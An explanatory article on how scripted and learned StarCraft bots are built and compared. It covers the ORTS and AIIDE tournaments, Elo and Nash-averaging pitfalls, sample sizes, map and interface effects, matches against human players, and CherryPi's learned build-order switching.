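# Learned policies and hand-scripted bots in real-time strategy games: what the benchmarks measure

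## Real-time strategy games, two kinds of player, and how bots are compared

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies without taking turns. A player usually wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Warcraft and Age of Empires are examples, but researchers usually use StarCraft, a science-fiction war game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998.

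Programs that play these games, known as bots, come in two main kinds. A scripted bot follows rules that people wrote. A learned policy, usually a neural network, is trained to choose actions based on what the player sees. If a network wins 80% of its games, it may be good at the game in general, or it may only have learned to exploit a weakness in one particular opponent. In the second case, it could lose to a different opponent or on a different map. Most of the difficulty in reading RTS benchmarks is telling these cases apart.

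### One game of StarCraft

In 2011, just after winning a tournament against other bots, the StarCraft bot Skynet played Oriol Vinyals. Vinyals had played StarCraft professionally and later worked on AlphaStar, DeepMind's learned player. Skynet played the Protoss, one of the game's three races, whose units are expensive and sturdy. Vinyals played the Terrans, whose army includes long-range siege tanks.

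Each side starts with a main building and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which pay for more workers, buildings, soldiers and upgrades. Each worker costs minerals now and earns them back later, so a player who trains many workers early will have a weak army at three minutes but a large income at ten. Players manage this trade-off with a build order, a planned sequence of buildings and units. The fog of war hides everything except the areas near a player's own units, so each side has to send scouts to see what the other is building. When armies meet, players control individual units, pulling back wounded ones and concentrating fire on one target. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro".

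In *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, Buro and Churchill (2012) report that Skynet opened well but then launched a hopeless early attack on a base defended by siege tanks. In the last battle, the bot fired at Vinyals's medics instead of the tanks, and the tanks broke through. Vinyals afterwards praised its macro and most of its micro, but criticised its strategic decisions and lack of scouting.

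### Why the game is hard for a program

The failed attack shows most of what makes StarCraft difficult. Its success depended on how many tanks were in the base, which the fog hides from any player who hasn't scouted, and on what Vinyals did while Skynet's army was walking there. Unlike chess players, who take turns, StarCraft players act at the same time, and their actions take time to complete.

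Players have little time to think. StarCraft runs at 24 frames per second, so the state of the game can change every 42 milliseconds. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, conservatively estimates that each unit has 10 sensible actions per frame. A player with 50 to 200 units then has between $10^{50}$ and $10^{200}$ combinations of orders to choose from in each frame, and a 25-minute game has 36,000 frames. Chess offers about 35 moves a turn for about 80 turns. In StarCraft, 400 units can be arranged on a map of 128 by 128 squares in about $10^{1685}$ ways, before counting anything else about the state of the game.

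These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because nearly all of those arrangements differ in ways that do not matter, such as a worker standing one square further left. But a program has to ignore these differences before it can look ahead at all, and the search methods that worked in chess do not give it a way to do this. People manage it without much trouble. Buro and Churchill consider this the main attraction of RTS games for research, since complexity alone would be a poor reason to study them.

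### To attack now or to wait

A scripted bot decides whether to attack by testing a condition in its code. UAlbertaBot, the University of Alberta's entry, used about the simplest condition possible and came second to Skynet in the 2011 tournament. According to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, the bot waited until it had a set number of Zealots (the basic Protoss foot soldier), then sent them at the enemy base continuously and never retreated. Because this rule counts only the bot's own soldiers, UAlbertaBot would make the same blunder as Skynet against a row of siege tanks.

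For 2012 the team added SparCraft, a fast simulator of StarCraft combat. The bot now simulated the coming battle, attacked if it won the simulation, and otherwise fell back towards its base. This is still a scripted bot, because people wrote both the simulator and the rule that uses its output. But the rule is much better because it takes account of the enemy's army, although it includes only the units the bot has found.

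A learned policy chooses actions using a neural network instead of hand-written conditions. The network takes in a long list of numbers describing the policy's own units and their positions, the enemy units in view, and the time elapsed. It passes these through layers of weights and outputs a probability for each action, say 0.7 for attacking and 0.3 for waiting. In imitation learning, training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the actions in recorded games. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network plays games itself, and training makes actions more probable when they led to a reward such as a win. If attacks on siege tanks usually ended badly during training, the probability of attacking drops when tanks come into view, but a policy that rarely met tanks in training may not have learned this response.

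*A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014) describes an early StarCraft experiment of this kind. In 2011, Shantia, Begue and Wiering trained neural networks to estimate the expected reward of attacking or fleeing for a single unit, and the program took whichever option had the higher estimate. In skirmishes with three units, it learned to beat StarCraft's built-in AI (the computer opponent that ships with the game) on average, but no version did so with six units.

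Hybrid bots combine scripted and learned parts. Most StarCraft bots have separate modules for economy, strategy and combat, so a programmer can keep the scripted economy and use a network for the attack decision. A bot can also use much less learning. The 2012 UAlbertaBot, for example, chose among three scripted openings based on its record against the current opponent. In a model-written bot, a language model writes the code, including the conditions for each decision, but during a game the bot makes decisions the same way a hand-scripted one does.

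A learned policy is sometimes harder to outwit than a script, but once training stops, its weights are as fixed as a script's rules. An opponent who finds a situation the policy handles badly can recreate it in every game.

### Buro's call and the ORTS contests

In 2003 Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, published *Real-Time Strategy Games: A New AI Research Challenge*. The extended version, *RTS Games and Real-Time AI Research*, by Buro and Furtak, says that programs had reached world-class level in slow, turn-based games with no hidden information, while the computer opponents in commercial RTS games were poor by human standards. People needed only a few games to find the weaknesses in a fixed set of rules. Buro and Furtak attributed the poor play to the market as well as the difficulty of the problem. Graphics sold games, so developers left only about 15%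 of processor time and memory for AI, and they offered no interface for outsiders to connect a better player.

Their answer was ORTS (Open Real-Time Strategy), a free game engine that Buro's group had begun in 2001. Its main technical novelty was enforcing the fog of war on the server, which keeps the full game state and sends each player only what that player's units can see. Commercial games of the time ran the whole simulation on every player's computer and hid parts of it only on the screen, so altered software could reveal the map.

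The engine made contests possible, and the organisers wanted them partly for measurement. In their 2005 proposal, *Complex Video Game AI Competitions at AIIDE'06*, Buro, Aha and colleagues complained that nobody could judge the significance of published results because the field had no baselines. They planned to have every entrant play on the same randomly generated maps.

The first contest, in June 2006, had three events: gathering resources, tank combat, and a small but complete RTS game. Only two programs entered the complete game, and *AI System Designs for the First RTS-Game AI Competition* (Buro, Bergsma and colleagues) describes both. The University of Michigan's bot collected minerals, built marines, and sent them out to explore and attack once it had enough. The Alberta bot built marines and kept them at home. Over 200 matches, Michigan won by 124 points to 74. Neither program ever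 expanded to a second source of minerals or built a tank, so the result ranks two crude attack rules and is very weak evidence of skill at the game.

Three years later the complete game again had two entrants. The results page of ORTS (2009) gives Blekinge 51 points from 72 two-game matches and BlackRose 21, and also lists 19 disconnections for BlackRose. If those counted as losses, part of Blekinge's lead came from BlackRose's unreliable software. By then a programming interface for StarCraft: Brood War had appeared, and the competitors moved to that game.

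### Three ways to score a bot

The simplest score is the win rate against one opponent. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure how well a bot plays against other opponents. A bot built to rush a slow-starting opponent can win every game against it and lose to all the others.

The win rate against a reference roster, a fixed set of opponents that every entrant plays, is a broader measure. Because the set is fixed, win rates can be compared from year to year, unlike those from an ordinary tournament, where the field changes. The win rate still depends on which opponents are in the roster, and programmers who know the roster can tune their bots to it.

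Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turn results into a single number per player. If players $a$ and $b$ have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, the predicted probability that $a$ wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 1/10, so $P = 1/1.1$, or about 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 32, times the difference between the result and the prediction. With a constant of 32, the 91% favourite gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss.

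Giving each player a single rating implies that a higher-rated player is favoured against every lower-rated one. It can't represent non-transitive results, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 90% of games. All three average 50%, so they get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even game for every pairing even though one player wins 90% of the time.

Now add two more copies of B to the pool, and let everyone play everyone else equally often.

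| Player | Against A | Against each B | Against C | Average with one B | Average with three Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% | 30% |

A's win rate has risen from 50% to 70% and C's has fallen from 50% to 30%, although no player has changed how it plays. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. Here that puts A about 120 points above B, and C about 120 below. A's lead of about 241 points over C predicts that A will win 80% of their games, but A loses 90% of them.

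Copies of a player can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle, though the effect is more dramatic with one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo gives A only about a 63% chance against C. Near-copies are a realistic worry in bot contests because the main StarCraft tournament has required entrants to publish their source code since 2011 so that newcomers could build on older bots.

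Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging. It treats the table of results as a game in which each side chooses a player, and finds the mixture of players that no choice can beat on average. Each player's score is its expected result against that mixture. In the example, the mixture is one third A, one third B and one third C. Adding copies of B only divides B's third among the copies, so the three stay tied. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method can discard most of the data and can be very sensitive to which players are included. Readers also can't learn from a tie that C beats A. They need the full table for that, so a benchmark that publishes every pairing is more useful than one that publishes only ratings.

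### How many games are enough

All these scores come from a finite number of games, so luck affects them. Suppose a bot wins 12 games out of 16, or 75%. A bot exactly as good as its opponent would win 12 or more about 4% of the time, and a bot with a true win rate of 90% would win 12 or fewer about 7% of the time. The usual 95% interval for the bot's true win rate runs from about 50% to about 90%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of between zero and roughly 380 points.

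More games narrow the range. In *AIIDE 2013 StarCraft Competition*, Buro and Churchill (2013) planned up to 200 games per pair of bots, and 150 wins out of 200 would put the true win rate between about 69% and 80%. This calculation assumes that the games are independent, but games between scripted bots can be far from independent. In 2011, several bots that attacked early beat the same opponents in the same way every time. If two bots repeat themselves exactly on each map, 200 games on ten maps provide about as much information as ten games.

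The 2011 tournament also produced a cycle among its top three bots. Churchill reports that Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. The first two results are beyond doubt. The third is less certain, since a fair coin comes up heads 19 or more times in 30 tosses about one time in ten. Even so, a rating built from these games would put Skynet far above Aiur, although their head-to-head games give no sign that Skynet was better.

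### Opponent, map, rules and interface

Apart from chance, two experiments with the same bot can produce different results because their setups differ, particularly in the opponent, the map, the rules of the game or the interface. Robertson and Watson found in 2014 that evaluation methods varied so much between papers that the results could not be compared, and they asked for a standard.

A change of map can affect results as much as the changes of opponent in the cycle above. In the 2013 tournament, a bot named Ximp finished fourth instead of third because it crashed in every game it played on one of the ten maps. It also matters whether entrants know the maps in advance, because a programmer can prepare for a known map by hand.

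Rule changes can make a strategy possible or impossible. One event in 2010 switched off the fog of war, and the winner, MimicBot, copied its opponent's build order, which the fog would have hidden, while looking for small economic gains. Simulators also change the rules, usually by leaving something out. SparCraft, for example, omits unit collisions and acceleration time. According to the simulator, one search program should have won 100% of a set of battles against StarCraft's built-in AI. It won 84% of them in the real game and did worst in those that required hit-and-run tactics.

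The interface is what a player can see and how fast it can give orders. A person sees one screenful of the map at a time and gives orders by clicking. A program on ORTS could command all its units in every tick of the game, usually more than eight times a second. In *On the Development of a Free RTS Game Engine*, Buro and Furtak note that this changes the balance of a game like StarCraft, whose strongest spells have to be cast by hand, one at a time. People cast them too slowly to get their full effect. A program has no such limit, so it can win battles against a human through speed alone, even if it is no better than Skynet at judging whether an attack is worth making.

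## Hand-written bots in the StarCraft: Brood War tournaments

BWAPI, the Brood War Application Programming Interface, drew researchers from ORTS to StarCraft in 2009. Its developers reverse-engineered the game so that BWAPI could read data such as unit positions from the running game's memory, pass them to the bot, and write the bot's orders back. The organisers of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition admitted in 2013 that one could see any such program as a cheating tool. Blizzard let them use BWAPI anyway and donated prizes, but asked them not to do anything similar with StarCraft II.

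By default, BWAPI hides information about any unit that has gone back into the fog, so bots have to scout as people do. But they can give orders to all their units at once, as on ORTS.

### How the tournaments work

Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the first StarCraft tournament in 2010 at AIIDE, an academic conference on AI in games. He started every game by hand on two laptops, which left time for only about 60 games in the main event. He therefore used a knockout format, and some people complained that the results depended on the luck of the draw. In 2011 the University of Alberta took over with software that ran games on 20 computers at once, so every bot could play every other 30 times. By 2017 the tournament had grown to 41,580 games, according to *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues.

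The bots play full games with the fog of war on. Under the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Rules*, the in-game score decides any game still unfinished after 86,400 frames, or one hour at normal speed. A bot should finish its calculations for each frame within 42 milliseconds. It forfeits the game if it takes more than 55 milliseconds in 320 frames, more than a second in ten frames, or more than ten seconds in one. These forfeits can affect the standings. In 2021 the runner-up, BananaBrain, lost 274 of its 1,350 games, 97 of them because it broke the time limits.

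In each round, every bot plays every other bot once on the same map. The bot with the highest overall win rate wins the tournament. Since 2012, bots have been able to save files about their opponents and read them in later games. The server releases new files only when a round is over, so no bot benefits from playing its games late in the round.

Two other events began in 2011. The tournament at the Computational Intelligence in Games (CIG) conference kept its maps secret until 2016. The Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT) started as coursework at Comenius University in Bratislava and streams its games live, one at a time. It attracts the most entrants, with 78 in the 2017–18 season.

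Between tournaments, bots play on online ladders such as BASIL, and their authors study the results. Jay Scott, who develops the bot Steamhammer, noticed there that one opening did relatively well against BananaBrain. He added that opening and a similar one to Steamhammer's tournament preparation, as he describes in *AIIDE 2022 what Steamhammer learned*.

### Overmind

The first winner, the Berkeley Overmind, played the Zerg, StarCraft's insect-like race. It relied on one kind of unit, the mutalisk, a fast flyer that can shoot while moving. Cheap ground troops and defensive towers protected its bases until the mutalisks were ready. The mutalisks then circled the enemy base and picked off undefended units until Overmind was strong enough to overwhelm its opponent.

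Overmind steered its mutalisks with potential fields. Each target attracts a unit and each threat repels it, with a strength that depends on distance, and the unit moves in the direction of the combined force. Human players usually stack their mutalisks, which makes it hard for an enemy to single out the weak ones. But according to EIS Blog's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), the Berkeley team found that some mutalisks in a stack don't fire. Overmind kept its mutalisks moving separately, which is easy for a program but very hard for a person using a mouse.

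Oriol Vinyals, the former professional who later beat Skynet, practised against the bot during its development, and the team called him its coach. He said in an interview with Groot (2018), *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team*, that the approach was based on expert rules. The bot was a hybrid that also used path search, a simple planner and some reinforcement learning, but most of its strategy was fixed in advance.

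After the tournament, the bot's developers found that early attacks by any of the three races easily beat this strategy. They did not enter the bot in 2011, and they also did not want to publish its code, which the new rules required.

### UAlbertaBot

Most bots of that period read their build order from a fixed list, but UAlbertaBot calculated its own. Its rules set a goal, such as a certain number of Zealots, and a search looked for the fastest way to reach it. The search simulated how long different sequences of workers, buildings and soldiers would take, and abandoned a sequence as soon as it couldn't beat the best one found so far. This worked well because a player's own production is fairly predictable. The search didn't assess whether Zealots were the right unit to build, which was left to the rules.

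Churchill and Buro also describe using search in combat. UAlbertaBot relied more on the SparCraft combat simulator in 2013, when it began to attack as soon as it had its first soldier and used the simulation to decide when to retreat. With this change and some bug fixes, the bot won that year's tournament.

The third part of the bot adapts to opponents. In 2012 it chose among its three openings with a formula called UCB-1. Suppose the bot has played an opponent $n$ times, $n_i$ of them with opening $i$, and won a share $w_i$ of those $n_i$ games. The opening's score is

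$$w_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

and the bot plays the opening with the highest score. The second term is larger for openings it has tried less often. For example, after 20 games, an opening with 6 wins in 10 games scores 1.37, while one with 2 wins in 5 scores 1.49. The bot therefore plays the second one next, in case its poor record was bad luck.

Bots lose games while they test openings. Churchill reports that UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% at the start of the 2012 tournament to 68.6% at the end. Two of its three openings were badly programmed, and it eventually learned to use only the Zealot rush. It finished third, but would have finished second if it had used that rush from the beginning. At CIG that year, the team switched the learning off and the bot did finish second.

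### Stardust

Stardust, a Protoss bot that Bruce Nielsen wrote in 2020, is much stronger than either. In 2021 it beat UAlbertaBot in 148 of 150 games. It has the same general design, with hand-written rules supported by calculation. According to its project page, *Stardust*, it uses one software library to analyse terrain and a modified version of another, FAP, to simulate combat. It also learns from past results to some extent. Nielsen says it is "mostly optimized for AI vs. AI tournaments".

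On the project page, Nielsen also bans people from entering modified copies of Stardust in competitions without permission. Nielsen's earlier bot, *Locutus*, was itself a modified copy of Steamhammer, which grew out of UAlbertaBot. In 2018 other people entered so many barely altered copies of Locutus that Nielsen wanted to prevent a repeat. Copies like these can change the rankings of other players, as the example of the three Bs showed.

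### Winners and margins

The table gives the top two bots at AIIDE in selected years. The figures up to 2015 come from *StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues.

| Year | Winner | Win rate | Runner-up | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Skynet | 88.9% | UAlbertaBot | 79.4% |
| 2012 | Skynet | 84.4% | AIUR | 72.2% |
| 2013 | UAlbertaBot | 84.5% | Skynet | 72.8% |
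| 2014 | IceBot | 85.9% | Ximp | 84.6% |
| 2015 | tscmoo | 88.5% | ZZZKBot | 87.8% |
| 2017 | ZZZKBot | 83.1% | PurpleWave | 82.5% |
| 2019 | Locutus | 90.2% | PurpleWave | 88.9% |
| 2021 | Stardust | 95.6% | BananaBrain | 79.7% |
| 2023 | BananaBrain | 84.5% | Stardust | 83.4% |

Iron, a bot in which each unit largely makes its own decisions, won in 2016. Stardust was second in 2022, and *PurpleWave* (2026) lists a second place for that bot in 2024. The organisers scheduled another tournament for October 2025, and the AIIDE conference has announced one for 2026.

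Since the entrants change every year, unmodified bots are a better guide to progress than the winners' win rates. In 2014 the organisers began entering the previous year's version of any bot whose author had not sent a new one. UAlbertaBot, the 2013 champion, fell to seventh place with its code unchanged. In 2021 a version of it finished last, with a win rate of 26.7%. So bots have become much better at beating other bots, but these results don't show how much they have improved against people, or against strategies that no bot in the tournaments uses.

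At CIG in 2012, many bots crashed on any map that was not 128 by 128 squares, and many crashed in test games when the built-in AI played a random race. The organisers also kept the maps secret, but this was a milder test because they mostly picked well-known league maps. The results were close to those at AIIDE, and the organisers later found that most entrants had not been exploiting map knowledge.

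### Why rushes did well

ZZZKBot came within one percentage point of winning in 2015 with one of the simplest plans in StarCraft. At the start of every game, it saved its first 200 minerals for the building that produces Zerglings, the cheap Zerg foot soldiers, and then attacked. It trained no extra workers first, so its economy was tiny and any opponent that survived the attack would have been far ahead. But Churchill and colleagues report that most bots lacked a proper defence and lost in very short games.

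An early attack is also easier to program than a full game. It involves few units and few decisions, and it may end the game before an opponent can use a better economy or stronger late-game units. But its success depends heavily on the opponents. In 2014 the top two bots both opened defensively. IceBot built bunkers, and Ximp surrounded its second base with cannons and held out until it had powerful flying ships. UAlbertaBot was still rushing with Zealots, and these defenses probably contributed to its fall in the standings that year.

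The scoring system favors bots that consistently beat weak opponents. In 2015 UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against every other bot, yet it finished fourth. It played a random race each game, and with one of the three races it could not beat some of the weaker bots, so it won only about two-thirds of its games against them. ZZZKBot lost its match-up with UAlbertaBot but finished well above it.

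The results table in *AIIDE 2023* shows that Stardust won more games than it lost against every opponent, including 52% against BananaBrain, but BananaBrain came first because it did better against most of the others. Nash averaging would have put UAlbertaBot first in 2015 and Stardust first in 2023, since no opponent had a winning record against either of them. The case for Stardust is weak, however, because two equal players could easily split 290 games 52% to 48% by chance.

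Results also varied widely between maps, which the overall figure does not show. According to *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot*, BananaBrain won 86% of its games against Stardust on one map and 14% on another, with about 29 games on each. This difference is too large to be ordinary sampling noise, although repeated games between the same two programs are not fully independent. With a different set of maps, either bot could have won the match-up easily.

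No bot beat all the others in 2017. The organisers' slides, *AIIDE 2019 Starcraft AI Competition*, show a cycle through that year's entire top ten, in which the first-placed bot beat the second, the second beat the tenth, and so on until the seventh beat the first. The slides report no real cycle of this kind in 2019.

### What memory does to a ranking

Once bots could record a loss to an early attack and switch strategies in later games, programmers had a reason to give their own bots several strategies. By 2017, ZZZKBot had four different rushes and chose among them based on its record against each opponent. It won both the AIIDE and CIG tournaments that year.

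The bot AIUR shows how much learning from earlier games can help. At the start of each game, it picks one of six strategies, called moods. *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* gives its record against that year's winner, tscmoo. AIUR lost all 19 games it played with four of the moods. It won 4 of 16 with the defensive mood and 21 of 55 with the aggressive one. By favouring the aggressive mood, it won 28% of its games against tscmoo. If it had chosen at random and each mood had kept the same win rate, it would have won about 10%. Against the whole field, its win rate rose from 63% early in the tournament to 73% at the end.

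When bots can learn between games, the ranking also depends on how long the tournament lasts. In 2017 Iron, which did not learn between games, led for most of the 110 rounds. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave improved slowly and passed it around round 85, so Iron would have won a tournament of 80 rounds. In 2023 BananaBrain passed Stardust at about round 145 of 290. The final win rate averages all rounds, so it combines how well a bot plays at first with how quickly it adapts to these particular opponents.

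Authors can also fill a bot's memory in advance. For AIIDE 2021, Steamhammer's author expected nine opponents and added invented wins to the bot's records. The notes for *Release 3.5.10* describe each invented win as a hint to try a promising opening a few times. The hints didn't help against Stardust, which won all 150 of its games against Steamhammer. The method is legal and sensible, but any wins it produces come partly from the author's research on those nine opponents, which would be of little use against a new one.

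### Matches against people

In an exhibition match at the 2010 event, =DoGo=, who had competed in the 2001 World Cyber Games, beat the top bots. EIS Blog's *Man vs Bot* then provided a more informative test. Its author, a keen player far below professional level, played the winner of each of the four events.

FreScBot, the winning bot in battles on flat ground, won six of eight games against the amateur. On maps with obstacles, the amateur used the terrain to beat it 3–0. MimicBot, the winner of the simplified game, lost to the amateur 2–1. Overmind lost all three full games, one against each race, including one to an early Zealot attack and one to fast Zerglings. The bots were therefore strongest where speed of control mattered most, and the amateur won more easily when terrain and strategy also mattered.

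According to Buro and Churchill, Vinyals beat the bot Skynet easily in 2011 because it could not adjust when he changed his strategy mid-game. Ontañón and colleagues report that the best bots earned skill grades of D to D+ on iCCup, a public ladder, while average amateurs were between C+ and B and professionals usually between A− and A+.

By 2017 the bots could beat weaker players. Sejong University in South Korea matched three people against three bots, with one game for each pairing. The bots were ZZZKBot, tscmoo and MJBOT, the last of which its developers had designed to play against people. A novice lost to the first two and beat MJBOT only because a programming error stopped the bot from finishing the game. A middle-level player lost all three games. The professional Byung-Gu Song won all three. Nine games are too few to measure the gaps precisely, but the results are what one would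 expect from bots at amateur level. Playing only one game per pairing also helped the bots, because people quickly find and exploit a bot's habits.

Čertický and colleagues describe a match in which a player noticed that a bot's unit would chase a Zergling whenever it came close. The player then used a single Zergling to lead the bot's army around the whole map while preparing the final attack. The bot may have correctly predicted each time that it would win the fight, but a combat simulation doesn't measure whether a fight is worth the time it takes to reach it. According to the competition's home page, the best human players still had an advantage over the bots as of 2024.

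### Testing skills separately

*A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2015) provides short scenarios that each test one ability, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

Four of the seven scenarios test unit control. In two of them, the bot has to win by kiting, which means shooting a stronger but slower enemy and moving away before it can strike back. The bot can avoid all damage in only the first of these. In the third, a worker has to survive as long as possible while an enemy chases it, and the fourth is a battle between equal armies. The other three scenarios test whether a bot can find a way past blocked passages, stop a Zealot rush, and replace a building that the enemy has destroyed.

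Three of the control scenarios use a measure called survivor's life, which adds up the square roots of the remaining units' hit points and divides the sum by the length of the fight. Taking square roots gives a higher score for keeping more units alive, because two damaged units can usually still do more harm than one healthy one. Two units with 50 hit points each add 14.1 to the sum, while one unit with 100 adds 10. The result is rescaled so that a quick defeat without hurting the enemy gets the lowest score.

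The StarCraft AI website lists scores for four bots. Higher is better in every column, and a dash means that there is no score.

| Bot | Kiting, no damage | Kiting, some damage | Being chased | Equal armies | Blocked passages | Stopping a rush | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreScBot | −0.09 | −0.12 | – | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| UAlbertaBot | −0.09 | 0.04 | – | 0.04 | – | −1.00 | 0.00 |
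| Skynet | −0.11 | 0.17 | – | 0.07 | – | – | – |
| Nova | 0.11 | – | 0.03 | – | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.00 |

The table is missing twelve of its 28 scores, so it can't be used to rank the bots overall, but several results are surprising given the bots' tournament records. Nova was the only bot with a positive score in the first kiting scenario, and Skynet had the lowest, although Skynet had won 78% of its games in the 2012 CIG tournament and Nova 52%. FreScBot, which had won both combat events in 2010, did not get a clearly positive score in any of its three scenarios.

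The most striking result is UAlbertaBot's score of −1 against the rush. The score is the share of the four attacking Zealots killed minus the share of the bot's own 25 units lost, so UAlbertaBot lost everything without killing any of the attackers, even though it had spent years beating other bots with its own Zealot rushes. Stopping this attack probably requires a wall of buildings at the entrance to the base. A tournament table would not show this weakness, because a loss to a rush counts the same as a crash, a forfeit on time or a defeat after an hour of good play.

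## Learning in the Brood War tournaments, from CherryPi to Pluto

Facebook AI Research entered a Zerg bot called CherryPi at AIIDE in 2017. It won 69% of its games and finished sixth, according to the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *AIIDE2017 StarcraftAICompetition* (2017). Facebook had already published research on learning to play StarCraft, but VRROOM's *Facebook Loses The StarCraft War For AI Bots* reports that the company used none of those ideas in that year's bot. CherryPi later won the 2017–18 SSCAIT season. For AIIDE 2018, the team added a neural network that could change the bot's plan during a game.

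Facebook AI Research announced the release of CherryPi's code, under the name TorchCraftAI, in *Hello, Github!*. According to the announcement, CherryPi consists of modules, like most StarCraft bots, and people can replace any of them with a trained model.

A trained module can have a narrow job. In TorchCraftAI's *Building Placement*, rules decide what to build and in which area of the map, and a network only picks the spot. The network receives the building type and a grid of the surroundings, including which squares units can walk on. Another module then does the building, and if that fails, the placement module tries again, possibly somewhere else. The developers trained the network first on example placements, then with reinforcement learning. They assumed that the best spot doesn't depend on strategy, but acknowledged that this isn't quite true. For instance, a player who expects a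 rush may want buildings that block the entrance to the base.

### Switching plans under the fog of war

The choice of build order has much more influence on a game. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018) describes how CherryPi learned to make this choice. The bot had 25 hand-written build orders, each a set of rules for playing an entire game, including when to take new bases and when to attack. Some produced many cheap units early, while others spent more on buildings and upgrades to get stronger units later. None was best against every strategy, so CherryPi needed to detect when its opponent had chosen one that beat its own, even though the fog hid most of the opponent's army.

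Every five seconds of game time, the network receives the number of units of each type that CherryPi owns and the number of enemy units it can see. It also receives the bot's resources and upgrades, the time, the map and the current build order, but no information about where anything is. The network is an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next, so a scouting report from minute five can still affect a decision at minute nine. For each build order, the network estimates CherryPi's chance of winning if it switches to that build order. CherryPi switches if another build order's estimate is at least 0.01 higher than the current one's. During the first six minutes, it ignores these estimates unless it detects an early attack, because it knows too little about the opponent.

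The team generated training data by running 2.8 million games in which CherryPi played other people's bots and switched build orders at random, every 8 to 13 minutes on average. The network learned to use the situation at each switch to predict whether CherryPi would win. In a shorter second stage, CherryPi mostly chose build orders based on the network's predictions, and the team trained the network on those games too.

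The team also tested two ways of dealing with the fog of war. The first gave the network a count of all enemy units that CherryPi had seen and not seen die, which many scripted bots keep. The second trained the network to also predict the opponent's true unit counts. BWAPI can reveal the whole map, so the true counts were available in training games, though not in matches.

| CherryPi's build orders | Training opponents | Unseen Locutus version | Unseen McRave version |
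|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 79.3% | 38.7% | 55.6% |
| Switching, visible enemies only | 87.8% | 63.5% | 70.6% |
| The same, with guessing exercise | 87.9% | 57.9% | 72.3% |
| Switching, remembered enemies | 88.6% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| The same, with guessing exercise | 88.8% | 60.0% | 72.5% |

Switching raised the network's win rate by about 9 percentage points against the training opponents and by 14 to 25 points against the two bots it had not trained against. The four versions of the network are hard to tell apart, since results against those two bots varied by 3 to 8 points between repeated sets of games. Keeping a record of enemy units seen earlier brought a small gain against the training opponents but not against the other two bots.

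This is decent evidence that the network learned more than how to beat particular programs, but the test was fairly mild. Other versions of both Locutus and McRave were among the training opponents, and the games used the same maps. The baseline was also weaker than the bot Facebook would send to a tournament, because CherryPi played equally many games from each starting build order, including those that worked badly against the opponent, and neither side could adapt between games. In a tournament, CherryPi would learn to avoid its worst openings, so switching build orders mid-game would probably add less.

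Gehring (2018), in *Build Order Switch Retraining Has Arrived*, describes the network switching build orders in a game against Locutus. CherryPi opened with an economy-heavy build order and saw no sign of an early attack. Shortly before the eight-minute mark, it switched to one that produced more Zerglings, just as Locutus's Zealots were arriving at CherryPi's second base. The Zealots did a lot of damage, but the Zerglings held them off and CherryPi won. In another game, against a bot called SAIDA, CherryPi switched to a build order that left it with too many Zerglings. It changed again at about 14 and a half minutes, too late to save the game. The network can only choose from the list, so it also depends on its programmers having written a suitable build order.

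### SAIDA wins AIIDE 2018

SAIDA had beaten CherryPi to first place at AIIDE that autumn. Eight developers at the Korean company Samsung SDS wrote the bot, which played Terran. Samsung SDS gives SAIDA's record as 2,484 wins and 106 losses, a win rate of 96% in a field of 27 bots. The tournament version of CherryPi won only 17% of its games against SAIDA in Facebook's internal tests, though SAIDA's average opponent in the tournament won about 4%.

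SAIDA was certainly stronger than CherryPi, but the size of its advantage depended a lot on the opponent. Steamhammer won 3 of 100 games against SAIDA and 20 of 100 against CherryPi, according to *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned*. The older bot AIUR did slightly better against SAIDA, winning 4% of its games compared with 2% against CherryPi, according to *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned*.

MIT Technology Review took the result as a sign that "old-school approaches can still sometimes win out". Samsung's team had coded SAIDA by hand to choose a strategy based on what its opponent was doing, and was still working on a reinforcement learning version. The second- and third-place teams, from Facebook and China, used machine learning.

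A mostly scripted bot won, but the tournament did not compare scripts with learning, because CherryPi was a hybrid. People had written its build orders, and most of its decisions still came from rules. If SAIDA's rules for fighting were better than CherryPi's, SAIDA could have won by 96% to 4% even if CherryPi's network always chose the best build order on its list. SAIDA may also have had learned parts. Samsung SDS said it had applied machine learning to 110,000 replays of professional games to make the bot more competitive, but did not explain what came of this. Facebook's test of CherryPi with and without switching is much better evidence on the value of learning, because everything else about the bot stayed the same.

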